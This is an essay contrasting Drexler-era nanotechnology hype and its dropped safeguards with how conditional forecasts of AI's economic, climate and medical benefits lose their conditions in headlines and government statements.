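Arguments about the conditions attached to optimism about AI are hard to settle while the technology is still changing. Nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre), is an older case. A medium-sized molecule is about one nanometre across. The field's best-known advocate published the promise and the warnings together in 1986, and from 2000 the US government spent heavily on research that went by the same name.

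### What Drexler promised and what he asked for

Coal and diamonds differ because of how their atoms are arranged. In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler starts from this fact and argues that all existing technology, from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in "unruly herds". He wanted machines that would place them individually. Living cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which reads genetic instructions to build proteins. Drexler took this as proof that programmable machines of this size are possible.

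Drexler's central device was the assembler, a machine no bigger than a protein that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. One assembler would be far too slow to make anything useful, so assemblers would first have to copy themselves. If each took twenty minutes to build a copy, one would become about a billion (2³⁰) in ten hours. *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) retells Drexler's example of a rocket engine. Workers pump assemblers into a vat with fuel, raw materials and a "seed" that holds the plans, and the engine is complete in less than a day. Drexler later called this kind of production molecular manufacturing. He expected it to make goods extremely cheap and to let doctors repair individual cells.

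The ability to copy is also the main danger. Assemblers that escaped might outcompete living things and turn the natural world into what became known as "grey goo". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 to advance the book's ideas, lists other dangers in its history of the book, including deliberate misuse, an arms race, economic disruption and use by oppressive governments. "For better or for worse," Drexler wrote, "the greatest technological breakthrough in history is still to come." He thought competition between countries was already driving the technology forward, and he didn't expect a ban to help because it would push the work underground or abroad.

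He therefore called for preparation. Researchers would do dangerous experiments in sealed laboratories, and assemblers would make only approved products. A large consortium would develop the core technology in the open, so that nobody would suspect anybody else of building a weapon. Knowledgeable juries would hear technical disputes and establish the facts that policymakers needed.

This is conditional optimism with a fairly specific list of tasks, more specific than most of the existential-hope writing Foresight publishes today. The list was less clear about who would do them. The plan also depended on whether anyone could build an assembler at all. Seventeen years after the book appeared, Keiper, who was sympathetic to Drexler, wrote that nobody knew how to build one.

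### From a Senate hearing to a billion dollars a year

In June 1992 Senator Al Gore invited Drexler to a hearing on technology for a sustainable world. The historian Patrick McCray describes the hearing in *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005), a study of how advocates sold nanotechnology to the US government. Drexler told the senators that control over individual molecules could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient than any method then known, and could raise living standards while using fewer resources. The passages McCray quotes are all about benefits. Gore was enthusiastic and referred to a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman had imagined arranging atoms one by one.

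Many scientists were scornful, and one critic called Drexler's following a "nanoreligion". The campaign for public money needed a more conventional advocate, and Mihail Roco, a Romanian-born mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), took on that role. He wanted a realistic research programme without the exaggerated claims. A workshop he helped to organise in 1997 produced a sober report noting that Japan and European governments were already funding comprehensive programmes.

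Exaggerated claims returned as the campaign intensified. In April 1998 Neal Lane, who became President Clinton's science adviser that year, described tiny medical probes and manufactured objects that could repair themselves to a House subcommittee. McCray traces the idea of self-repairing objects directly to Drexler. In March 1999 Roco presented a plan costing about $500 million a year to Lane and another White House official, Thomas Kalil. The government's brochure for the public was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*.

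Congress held a hearing that June. The most persuasive witness was probably Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a ball-shaped carbon molecule. Smalley said that many scientists felt they were about to enter "a golden new era", and drew on his own experience of cancer to describe the medical benefits. He wanted somebody bold enough to commit the country to nanotechnology.

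Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech on 21 January 2000. He asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the contents of the Library of Congress, and tests that could find a tumour only a few cells across. Lane and Kalil (2005) recall in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* that the library and tumour examples came from a list of "ambitious but plausible" challenges, which officials had chosen partly because they were easy to explain.

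Clinton did attach a condition. He said the government had to pay for the research because some of these goals would take twenty years or more. Lane and Kalil list this among five arguments that advocates made for the programme, none of which was about preparing for a dangerous technology. The other four were that nanotechnology might matter as much as the steam engine, that it would revive the physical sciences, that it would attract young people to science, and that the United States could still take the lead.

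| Year | US federal money for nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| 1997 | $115 million |
| 2000 | $270 million |
| 2001 | $495 million requested; Congress provided $422 million according to Lane and Kalil, or $465 million according to McCray |
| 2004 | Almost $1 billion |
| 2005 | Over $1 billion |

In December 2003 President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which authorised another $3.7 billion over four years. By then science managers were forecasting that the world market for nanotechnology goods would reach $1 trillion by 2015 and that making them would take two million workers.

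### What the money paid for

The programme, called the National Nanotechnology Initiative, covered research on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across that have new and useful properties because they are so small. It did not set out to build assemblers. Plenty of ordinary chemistry and materials science fits its definition, and Keiper reports that one NSF official told Congress that photography was a branch of nanotechnology. Lane and Kalil's examples of progress include gold particles that heat up and destroy cancer cells, and iron particles that clean polluted groundwater. The first products in shops were things like sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers.

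Some lawmakers talked as if they were funding Drexler's machines. During a House debate in November 2003, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas looked forward to moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The New Atlantis, the journal Keiper edited, quoted him as evidence that politicians believed in the revolutionary version of nanotechnology. The journal was right about the rhetoric, but a few speeches can't show why hundreds of members voted as they did. McCray also found more ordinary motives, for instance that Senator Trent Lott liked the idea of research centres in Mississippi.

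An early version of the 2003 Act would have tested Drexler's ideas by ordering a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing and, if possible, a timeline and research agenda. Late in the process, somebody changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join into a structure on their own. In 1986, Drexler had already described how biologists mixed the proteins of a virus in a test tube and got working viruses. He compared this to shaking a box of car parts and finding an assembled car inside. Read literally, the new wording called for a study of whether self-assembly was possible, which biologists had already shown.

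The NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, helped bring about the change. According to The New Atlantis, one of its officials admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

In one respect, it was reasonable to drop the warnings along with the assemblers, because a laboratory that makes fabric coatings doesn't need protection against self-replicating machines. But the promises that depended on assemblers should have gone too. Anyone who stopped mentioning grey goo but still promised objects that repair themselves was promising the benefits of a machine that the programme had no plan to build.

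### The risks officials did study

Officials paid attention mainly to the risks of what they were funding. Very small particles can be more reactive than larger ones of the same material, which makes some of them better catalysts and may make some of them poisonous. The National Toxicology Program began testing carbon nanotubes and other new materials. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) funded research on where such particles go in the environment, and regulators examined whether existing chemical laws were adequate for materials whose properties depend on their size.

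From the start, the initiative also had a budget category for societal implications and education, and it later made "responsible development" one of its four main goals. The 2003 Act ordered a study of responsible development.

Lane and Kalil, who had good reason to defend the programme, wrote in 2005 that less than 1% of its budget went to the EPA's work on health and environmental effects. They wanted more, partly because they thought an unmanaged health risk could stall the whole field. Safety was therefore a precondition for them as well, but they meant safety from toxic dust. They wrote less about arms races and oppression, though they accepted that small groups were gaining more power to destroy.

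### Did fear keep assemblers out?

In April 2000, while Congress was considering Clinton's budget, *Wired* magazine published an essay by Bill Joy, who was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology because he had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that private companies would make genetics, nanotechnology and robotics cheap and widely available, unlike nuclear weapons, which only a state can build. He particularly feared that self-replicating assemblers might destroy the biosphere. McCray says Joy urged a moratorium on further research.

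Supporters of the initiative had just watched public opinion turn against genetically modified foods. At a Senate hearing in May 2000, Senator Christopher Bond mentioned the "hysteria and fear" about these foods. Three years later Vicki Colvin, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, told Congress that her field had to avoid the same path from "wow" to "yuck".

Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, argues that fear of this kind shaped the programme. He says that researchers from many fields adopted the word "nanotechnology" for its glamour and stretched it to cover their own work, and that their leaders then tried to exclude the original idea, partly because they feared that public concern about its dangers would interfere with funding. A *National Journal* article, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *National Journal covers NAS molecular manufacturing review*, also describes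 a faction that wanted to protect federal support by calling the technology evolutionary.

The evidence for this is mixed. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy influenced the congressional debate in the summer of 2000, and Congress approved most of the money. Foresight claims in *Is the Revolution Real?* that Smalley dismissed Joy's concerns because he was worried about funding. But Smalley's doubts predated Joy's essay. In 1999 he told a congressional subcommittee that Drexler's version was "just a dream" and would always remain one.

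The timing of the public attacks fits Drexler's account better. The British physicist Richard Jones, a sceptic, says in Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology and visions of the future (part 1)* (2007) that scientists seldom invoked Drexler's vision in the initiative's early days but didn't go out of their way to refute it either. He thinks having it in the background may have been useful. Then in September 2001 *Scientific American* published stinging criticisms by Smalley and another chemist, George Whitesides. By then the initiative had its funding, and Joy had made the association with Drexler embarrassing. Most likely, many scientists had sincerely doubted the idea for years but saw a reason to say so loudly only when it began to threaten them.

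Mark Modzelewski, president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, gave the simplest reason for changing the study. *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, a Foresight post, quotes him as saying that legitimate scientists had no interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". He also described Drexler's defenders as people in their mothers' basements. If scientists were so sure the ideas were fiction, a study would have done the industry little harm and might have ended the argument.

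### The scientific case against assemblers

Drexler and Smalley debated molecular assemblers in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003, two days before Bush signed the Act. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange as a dispute over whether a device could position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions. Drexler had earlier replied to Smalley that if atomically precise structures were impossible, life would be impossible too. *The New Atlantis* described the two men as talking past each other. Smalley finished by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children", which may have been true but has no bearing on whether assemblers would work.

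Jones's objections are more useful because he states them as research questions. In *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, Drexler described gears, bearings and motors made of stiff, diamond-like material and working in a vacuum. Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* covers the problems Jones saw in this design.

One difficulty is that a tiny gear is nearly all surface, and atoms at a surface often rearrange themselves. Some small diamond clusters have a coating more like graphite, so a gear might not keep its designed shape. Heat is another difficulty, because it makes everything at this scale shake. Drexler had calculated that the tip of a molecular arm could stay steady to within the width of an atom. Jones accepted that this was necessary but doubted that it was enough, because the supports and all the other moving parts would also be shaking. Friction would add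 more heat, and where Jones could compare the estimates in *Nanosystems* with computer simulations, they were much too low.

The machines would also need a motor, which Drexler had only outlined. They would have to take in raw materials while keeping out stray water and oxygen molecules, which would damage the mechanism. Cells have pumps that select molecules, but those pumps are flexible and make mistakes, whereas Drexler's machines would need a rigid, almost perfect one. Finally, Jones saw no route from existing tools to the first working assembler.

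In 2008, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two supporters of molecular manufacturing, answered a later article by Jones. In a letter that the Foresight Institute reprinted in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, they called several of his points well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers". For example, they said gears would sit inside sealed housings, where particles in the body couldn't jam them. This would prevent jamming, but it doesn't answer Jones's question about how anything would get in and out through the seal.

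Jones also thinks Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. Cells prove that sophisticated molecular machines are possible, but evolution has adapted those machines to work in water, with soft parts that suit the constant shaking. Jones concludes that a radical nanotechnology might be possible but would look more like biology than engineering. If so, Drexler was wrong about the mechanism, but some of his warnings might still apply to whatever replaced it.

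Jones said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal for molecular manufacturing, he would reject it but offer $2 million for preliminary studies, which doesn't sound like an attempt to suppress a dangerous idea. He also said that nobody had conspired to withhold the money, and that very few scientists had applied for it because very few thought the idea had "the remotest chance of working". The shortage of applicants is not quite independent evidence, since young researchers may avoid a subject that their seniors ridicule.

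Better evidence comes from outside the United States. In a comment on The New Atlantis' website around the end of 2009, Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was American. He said the quarrel over Drexler didn't matter in China, Korea or Japan, where researchers went where the technology led. If fear for American budgets had been the only obstacle, one of these countries could have pursued assemblers and gained an enormous advantage. None did, and technical difficulty explains this much better than fear does.

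### The 2006 verdict

The altered study went ahead. The law asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether molecular self-assembly was feasible "for the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale", as reprinted by the National Academies. This wording was broad enough for the council's committee to consider molecular manufacturing after all. According to The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* (2005), one reviewer said that if the committee didn't, "we can all go home!"

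Drexler presented his ideas to the committee in Washington in February 2005. Keiper (2005), in *Molecules, machines and miracles*, reported that Don Eigler of IBM, the first person to move individual atoms in a controlled way, called Drexler's ideas "speculation", "supposition" and "fantasy" there.

The committee's report appeared in 2006 and was more favourable to molecular manufacturing than Eigler had been. Drexler summarised its findings on the subject, and Keiper thought the summary fair. The committee found that the analysis of molecular manufacturing rested on accepted science and addressed the main technical questions, but that only experiments could show whether the technology would work. It concluded that research in this direction deserved support.

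Three years later Keiper wrote that none of the government's nanotechnology money had gone to Drexler's kind of research, not even to the exploratory experiments the council wanted. Jones disputed part of this, saying that researchers had done a lot of work on carrying out chemical reactions with the tip of a microscope and that the initiative had no doubt paid for some of it. But he said the technique had proved harder and less useful than people had hoped.

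The government spent billions of dollars without settling the question on which Drexler's promises and most of his warnings depended. Lawmakers might have learned whether they needed the sealed laboratories if the government had spent a few million dollars researching Jones's questions.

### Grey goo without the precautions

Drexler complains that popular culture kept the grey goo and dropped his explanation of how to avoid it. His safeguards, which included sealed laboratories and an open consortium, make a much duller story. Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey* (2002) helped to spread the fear of grey goo.

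By then, Drexler had also changed the design. He and others had concluded that swarms of free-living assemblers were an inefficient way to make things. He now proposed a desktop factory, about the size of a microwave oven, that would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished products. A machine that can't move or feed itself is much less likely to spread out of control, but most people had heard only about the swarms.

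Foresight concedes in its history that Drexler's own description of grey goo became "a major impediment" to scientists taking him seriously. The scientists didn't want the public to expect medical miracles they couldn't perform, or to blame them for dangers they thought impossible. His most vivid warning therefore made the people who would have had to act on it less willing to listen.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) noticed a similar imbalance in *Don't Count Society Out*, their reply to Joy. They wanted to stop threats from "looming out of proportion" while the solutions shrank to insignificance. They blamed the tunnel vision of technological prophecy, which leaves out how society will respond to a new machine.

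Officials and investors therefore repeated the benefits Drexler described without the dangers. Novelists and worried readers did repeat the dangers, but both groups left out the precautions he recommended.

### How the forecasts turned out

Whether nanotechnology became a trillion-dollar market by 2015 depends mostly on what counts as nanotechnology. Jones pointed out in 2007 that computer chips had already shrunk to the nanoscale, so a forecaster could get a much larger number by including the electronics industry than by counting only products that the new research had made possible. In 2005 Lane and Kalil still described commercial nanotechnology as being in its infancy, and complained that companies couldn't reliably buy good nanotubes.

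Some of the modest predictions came true. Jones thought it realistic to hope for tiny carriers that would deliver drugs more effectively. Fatty nanoparticles, made without assemblers, later provided a large benefit by carrying the active ingredient in two of the main COVID vaccines.

The radical promises have fared worse. In 1996 Foresight set up a $250,000 prize for the first team to build both a working nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale computing device. Twenty years later, nobody had claimed it. By 2015, "nanotechnology" often referred to "substantially unrelated areas" of materials science and device-making, according to Open Philanthropy's (2015) published notes of a conversation with Drexler that year. Drexler's supporters had begun calling their goal atomically precise manufacturing instead.

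### Assemblers and AI

Drexler and Joy both connected nanotechnology with AI. Drexler expected AI to automate engineering design, which would make assemblers far more useful, and Foresight still treats nanotechnology and AI as the central technologies of the future. Joy feared both. Lane and Kalil replied in 2005 that most scientists disagreed with his specific scenarios, naming both self-replicating assemblers and superhuman AI "with its own agenda." Assemblers remain theoretical, but employees of the leading AI companies now petition their government about superhuman AI, so the scientists' doubts were a better guide to the danger of assemblers than to the danger of AI.

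Nanotechnology and AI also differ in their sources of funding. Nanotechnology's advocates went to the government because companies wouldn't pay for research with such distant rewards, and a frightened Congress could have ended the programme. AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, so they can talk about danger without risking most of their funding, and some of their leaders often do.

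The initiative could also separate the useful part of nanotechnology from the frightening part, because products such as sunscreen don't need assemblers. Supporters of Tool AI hope for a similar separation, but it is harder for them because AI companies already sell agents that work on their own, while nobody in 2003 was making money from assemblers.

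## How does "could, if" turn into "will" in public claims about AI?

Nanotechnology's promises lost their warnings over the fourteen years between Drexler's book and Clinton's speech, but a claim about AI can lose its condition within a single page. The UK government's press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) begins with the promise that AI "will deliver a decade of national renewal". Further down, officials wrote that AI can raise productivity "if AI is fully embraced", and that the gains could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year "if fully realised". This change from a conditional claim to an unconditional one can be called slippage.

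A careful claim may contain a hedge, a condition or both. Hedges such as "could" and "maybe" show that the writer isn't sure. A condition such as "if AI is fully embraced" also shows what the outcome depends on. Writers often keep the hedge and drop the condition, which leaves readers suitably cautious but unaware of what anybody would have to do for the outcome to happen.

### How a claim loses its condition

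The simplest way is to cut the conditional clause. When the British government announced its AI plan in 2024, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate of gains of up to 1.5% a year and added that the exact effect "hinges on the wider development and adoption of AI". The OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, an entry in a database of national policies, keeps that wording. ITPro's *UK government launches AI ‘action plan’ to drive national adoption* repeated the estimate but shortened the condition to "by exploiting AI".

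A headline can turn a possibility into a prediction by changing one verb. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that widespread adoption of AI "could help stoke a productivity surge", under the headline *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*. "Will" is only one letter shorter than "could", so a lack of space doesn't explain the change.

Some writers present the top of a range as the expected result. The IMF's *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth* (2024) models two scenarios for Britain, in which AI raises output by almost 10% or by 16%. Simon Jones (2024) put only the higher figure in the headline *AI set to fuel UK economic growth by 16%, IMF forecasts*. The consulting firm BCG did the same with its own research. BCG's *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* gives scenarios from £400 billion to £1 trillion over a decade. According to the main report by BCG (2026),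 off-the-shelf tools would bring only the £400 billion, so the £1 trillion in the title depends on companies also rebuilding much of their work around AI.

Public claims can credit the benefits of one kind of AI to AI in general. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) examined 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. Only four concerned consumer generative AI, such as chatbots. The other 150 concerned "traditional" AI, such as programs that forecast the wind or interpret satellite images. SEJ nevertheless titled its news summary of the findings *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof*. Google's best-known claim had been that "AI could mitigate 5 to 10%" of emissions. The headline changed "could" to "will", replaced a 5–10% reduction with saving the planet, and credited the result to generative AI, which the companies had hardly mentioned.

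In 2005, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a less innocent pattern and named it after the motte-and-bailey castle. People want to live on the castle's pleasant land, the bailey, but retreat to its tower, the motte, when attacked. In an argument, a speaker makes a bold claim (the bailey), defends a more modest one (the motte) when critics object, and returns to the bold claim when they leave.

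British ministers have also made both conditional and unconditional claims about AI. In January 2025 the government said that AI "will deliver" renewal. That summer, when a member of the House of Lords asked the Treasury how AI would affect growth, the minister answered that it could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year, "if we embrace it fully and safely" (Livermore, *Business*, 2025). In 2026 the government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* began its introduction with "AI will transform the global economy".

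This sequence isn't evidence that anyone meant to mislead. Different people wrote the three texts, and the bold claims differ. Press officers want a strong first line, while officials who draft answers to Parliament want one that nobody can fault, so a government can move between bold and cautious claims without anyone planning it. The more cautious wording also added a condition about safety, which the IMF's description of its scenarios doesn't mention.

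### Seven per cent of the world economy

In March 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI "could eventually increase annual global GDP by 7%", or almost $7 trillion. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues explained this estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They judged that AI could take over tasks of moderate difficulty in 13 of the 39 work activities in a US database, which came to about a quarter of all American work. They then assumed that AI would displace about 7% of workers, that most of these would find slightly less productive jobs, and that many other workers would get more done.

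The result was an extra 1.5 percentage points of American productivity growth a year for ten years. The figure ranged from 0.3 with much weaker AI to 2.9 with much stronger AI. If adoption took thirty years instead of ten, the annual boost would be a third as large. The economists considered these effects so uncertain that they left them out of the bank's baseline forecasts.

In *A new look at the economics of AI*, an article for MIT's business school, Walsh wrote that AI "will increase global GDP by $7 trillion — or 7% — over 10 years", and attributed the prediction to Goldman Sachs. Walsh's version replaced Goldman Sachs's "could" with "will" and omitted its words about widespread adoption, although Walsh was introducing a much lower estimate and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

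The article also left out when the ten years start. In the bank's model, they begin when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, a point that electric motors and personal computers took around twenty years to reach. Most readers would take "over 10 years" to mean the next ten.

In the original, the economists don't show how they calculated their 7% figure for world GDP. They put the worldwide boost at 1.4 points a year for the countries they cover, which compounds to about 15% over ten years, roughly twice that figure. They expected poorer countries to benefit later, which may account for some of the difference.

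The lower estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), in which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects 5% of all work and makes it 13% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.13, or about 0.65%. Acemoglu's own upper limit was 0.66% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that he expected GDP to rise by 1.1% to 1.6% over the same period.

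Acemoglu's figures are for the United States, so they should be compared with Goldman's 1.5 points a year for America, not with the 7% for the world. Over ten years, 1.5 points a year compounds to about 16%, which is at least ten times Acemoglu's estimate for GDP. Some of the gap comes from the starting date, because Acemoglu counts the next ten years and Goldman counts ten years of widespread use.

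Acemoglu's estimate is conditional too. He based it on existing studies of how much AI helped with particular tasks, so it holds only if later AI is about as useful as the AI in those studies. Later AI has turned out to be far more capable. Goldman's weakest scenario, in which AI could do little more than find the main point of a short article, is also long out of date.

Adoption is now the more doubtful condition. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36% of American businesses and 34% of British ones used AI in mid-2025. That isn't far from Goldman's halfway mark, but the IMF paper warns that such surveys are a poor guide to how effectively companies use AI. *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (Lokmat Times, 2026) reported that the IMF's chief economist said in April 2026 that AI's effects were not yet visible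 in the data.

Goldman's economists have been more careful than the people who quote them. A year after the first report, Joseph Briggs said in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that he didn't expect an effect that large until many more companies used AI in their regular work. When the bank did make a forecast, in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, it expected AI to add 0.4 percentage points to American growth by 2034.

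### Forty-seven billion pounds a year

The £47 billion in the British press release also started as a scenario. The IMF put Britain's gain at 0.9% to 1.5% a year. Over ten years, those rates compound to 9.4%, or "almost 10%", and 16%, which match the IMF's two scenarios. Ministers used the higher rate. Britain's economy is worth about £3 trillion, and 1.5% of that is £45 billion, so £47 billion is roughly the value of one year's extra growth. Each year's gain would be added to the one before.

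In the 16% scenario, "fully embraced" means heavy investment as well as enthusiasm. Total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from the same workers and equipment, rises by less than 4%. Most of the rest has to come from companies investing in more equipment and software.

This also explains why the IMF can appear to have cut its estimate by two thirds when Bellon and colleagues cite British gains of only 0.1% to 0.5% a year. They were measuring total factor productivity, and 4% over ten years is about 0.4% a year, which is within their range.

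The IMF had been cautious about AI from the start. Its July 2024 report on Britain's economy listed AI as a possible upside, with "high uncertainty surrounding its impact on productivity". Three months earlier, Bloomberg Law's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) had reported that the IMF predicted AI "will increase productivity by 0.9% to 1.5% a year".

Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy* repeated the £47 billion claim with both of its "ifs". Version 1's *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a technology company's blog post, kept "could" but left out both conditions and "as much as". It also left out "each year", which made the benefit sound smaller than the government had suggested. Intelligent Data Centres' *UK Government unveils £47bn AI investment plan* presented the possible benefit as planned investment, although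 the new private investment that ministers announced was £14 billion.

### Five to ten per cent of emissions

Google began claiming in late 2023 that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5–10% by 2030, about as much as the European Union emits. The EU does produce around 6% of the world's emissions. Google's chief sustainability officer repeated the claim in an opinion article, and the press and academic papers picked it up from there. Google was still making the claim in April 2025, in a policy document aimed at the EU.

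This claim kept its "could" and its condition that people scale up existing applications, but the description of its evidence changed. Google wrote that "research shows" the reduction. Joshi traced the links back to a 2021 blog post by BCG, which had based the figure on its "experience with clients". Google had presented an impression consultants formed at work as a research finding, and most people who quoted the number had no way of knowing that.

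In 2025, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, made adoption an explicit assumption. Its *AI and climate change* estimated that, in a "Widespread Adoption Case", existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, and added "if realised". The agency expected data centres to emit at most 500 million tonnes if AI grew quickly. The saving would be nearly three times as large, but it may not happen, whereas the data centres are already running.

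IEA staff wrote in the Italian energy magazine RiEnergia that fears of AI greatly worsening climate change appear overstated, as do hopes that AI alone will solve it. Axios' headline, *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), included only the first point, though the article explained that the agency saw AI as neither devil nor saviour. The IEA has since found that AI's energy use is growing faster than the use of AI to save energy, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. This suggests that people are not yet using AI to save energy on the scale its climate benefits depend on.

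A condition can also end up in a footnote. Google's 2025 environmental report credits a tool that maps sunny roofs with helping its partners avoid six million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times what the tool emits. Joshi read the notes and found that the six million tonnes were the savings from all the solar panels involved. The figure would measure the tool's effect only if nobody would have installed any of those panels without it.

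Joshi's wider count is useful but limited. Published academic papers supported 26% of the 154 claims, and 36% had no evidence. But the claims came from only eight sources, which Joshi chose for their prominence, and environmental campaign groups commissioned the work. Joshi also classed small, specialised generative systems as "traditional", which makes the contrast with chatbots look sharper. Joshi accepts that AI has some real climate benefits but disputes that they will outweigh the harm.

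### Curing all disease

When Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan launched their science programme in 2016, they hoped to help scientists "cure, prevent or manage all diseases" by the end of the century. The word "manage" matters because doctors can manage HIV and diabetes with lifelong drug treatment, but this doesn't end either disease. Chan said at the time that the goal didn't mean nobody would ever get sick.

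By 2025 the predicted date had moved much closer. In April that year Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that designing a drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. He added that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". When the interviewer asked whether he meant the end of disease, Hassabis said that it was within reach and gave a more specific timescale than "one day": "maybe within the next decade or so".

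Hassabis hedged both statements, but he didn't name a condition in either. The obvious condition is testing, which a drug needs however quickly AI designs it. If trials take seven years, a drug has to enter them within the first three years to arrive within the decade. Most drugs that enter trials also fail. His forecast therefore requires much faster trials, or AI good enough to make most trials succeed, and researchers would have to achieve this for thousands of diseases at once.

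### What governments say it depends on

Governments name conditions for AI's benefits, but mostly ones that call for more AI, sooner. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President J. D. Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and promised policies to make workers more productive and better paid. The benefits he described therefore depended on electricity, chips, light regulation and help for workers. He acknowledged that some safety concerns deserved attention, but he didn't say that anything depended on resolving them.

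The White House's *AI Action Plan*, published that July, promises "a new golden age of human flourishing" if America wins the AI race. This is an odd condition, because beating China wouldn't by itself make an AI system safe or cure anybody. More usefully, the plan says that slow adoption by large organisations is holding back the benefits. It also says that researchers poorly understand how the most advanced systems work inside, and recommends funding research on this and on controlling AI. But it presents this poor understanding mainly as a problem for using AI where lives are at stake, such as in defence, and doesn't make the golden age depend on solving it.

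British ministers mostly make AI's benefits depend on adoption. In a written answer in November, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2025), a minister said that "AI adoption could add" £55–140 billion to the economy in 2030. Four months later, the same minister used more conditional wording in *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), writing "widespread AI adoption could" and "potentially adding", which shows that conditions can also return to a claim.

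Industry has encouraged the bolder version. The government followed its January 2025 press release with endorsements from about twenty companies and other organisations, many of which sell AI or the computing power it needs. Amodei wrote that the plan "could help unlock AI's potential". A director at the Tony Blair Institute, which has received large donations from Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, wrote that "AI is no longer an if, or even a when". He was referring to AI's arrival, but the press release was about its benefits, which still depended on two "ifs" in the government's own text.

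Bellon and colleagues list more conditions than any of these politicians. They think Britain's gains from AI depend on infrastructure, finance for new ideas, suitable regulation, skills and open trade, and they find bottlenecks in all five. In their model, halving the regulatory constraints and training more people in AI would together increase the gains by two thirds. A minister could more easily decide what to do first from this analysis than from a promise of national renewal.

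Some politicians have noticed the problem. In the summer of 2026, a committee chair in the UK Parliament cited a *Financial Times* report that the new prime minister's team was worried about "unfettered tech boosterism" in the American approach to AI.

### Warnings lose their conditions too

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out a condition of their claim. In the book, they argue that everyone will die if somebody builds such an AI "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI.

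The missing condition affects what people should do. Someone who knows only the title would conclude that superintelligence is fatal however people build it, so the only sensible aim is never to build it. The full sentence leaves open the possibility that better techniques or deeper understanding could make it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that nobody is close to having either, so the title is accurate for any superintelligence that companies could build soon. That defence is reasonable, but a booster could also use it to justify leaving out a condition he expects people to meet.

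The Goldman Sachs report also warned that AI could "expose the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs to automation". The BBC's headline was that AI could "replace" the equivalent of 300 million jobs, but Hatzius and colleagues had suggested that AI would replace about 7% of American jobs and assist people in another 63%. Optimists and pessimists could therefore quote an exciting or alarming number from the report and omit its assumptions.

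Critics of AI companies have overstated Joshi's findings in the same way. He found that 26% of the claims cited published papers, so 74% did not. Stand.earth, one of the groups behind the study, described those 74% as "unproven" in the headline of *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026). Two months later, Global Warming Is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI’s Climate Benefits* (2026) said the report had found 74% of big tech's claims to be a "hoax". But a claim with a weak source may still be true, and some of the 154 claims came from the IEA and a group of academics rather than technology companies. Joshi's own title includes the word "hoax", which probably contributed to the overstatement.

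### What a handful of examples can't show

These examples show how "could, if" turns into "will", but not how often. Anyone who looks for altered claims will find them, and will tend to overlook articles like Computer Weekly's, which copied the sentence correctly. The examples also can't show whether boosters drop conditions more often than people who warn about AI.

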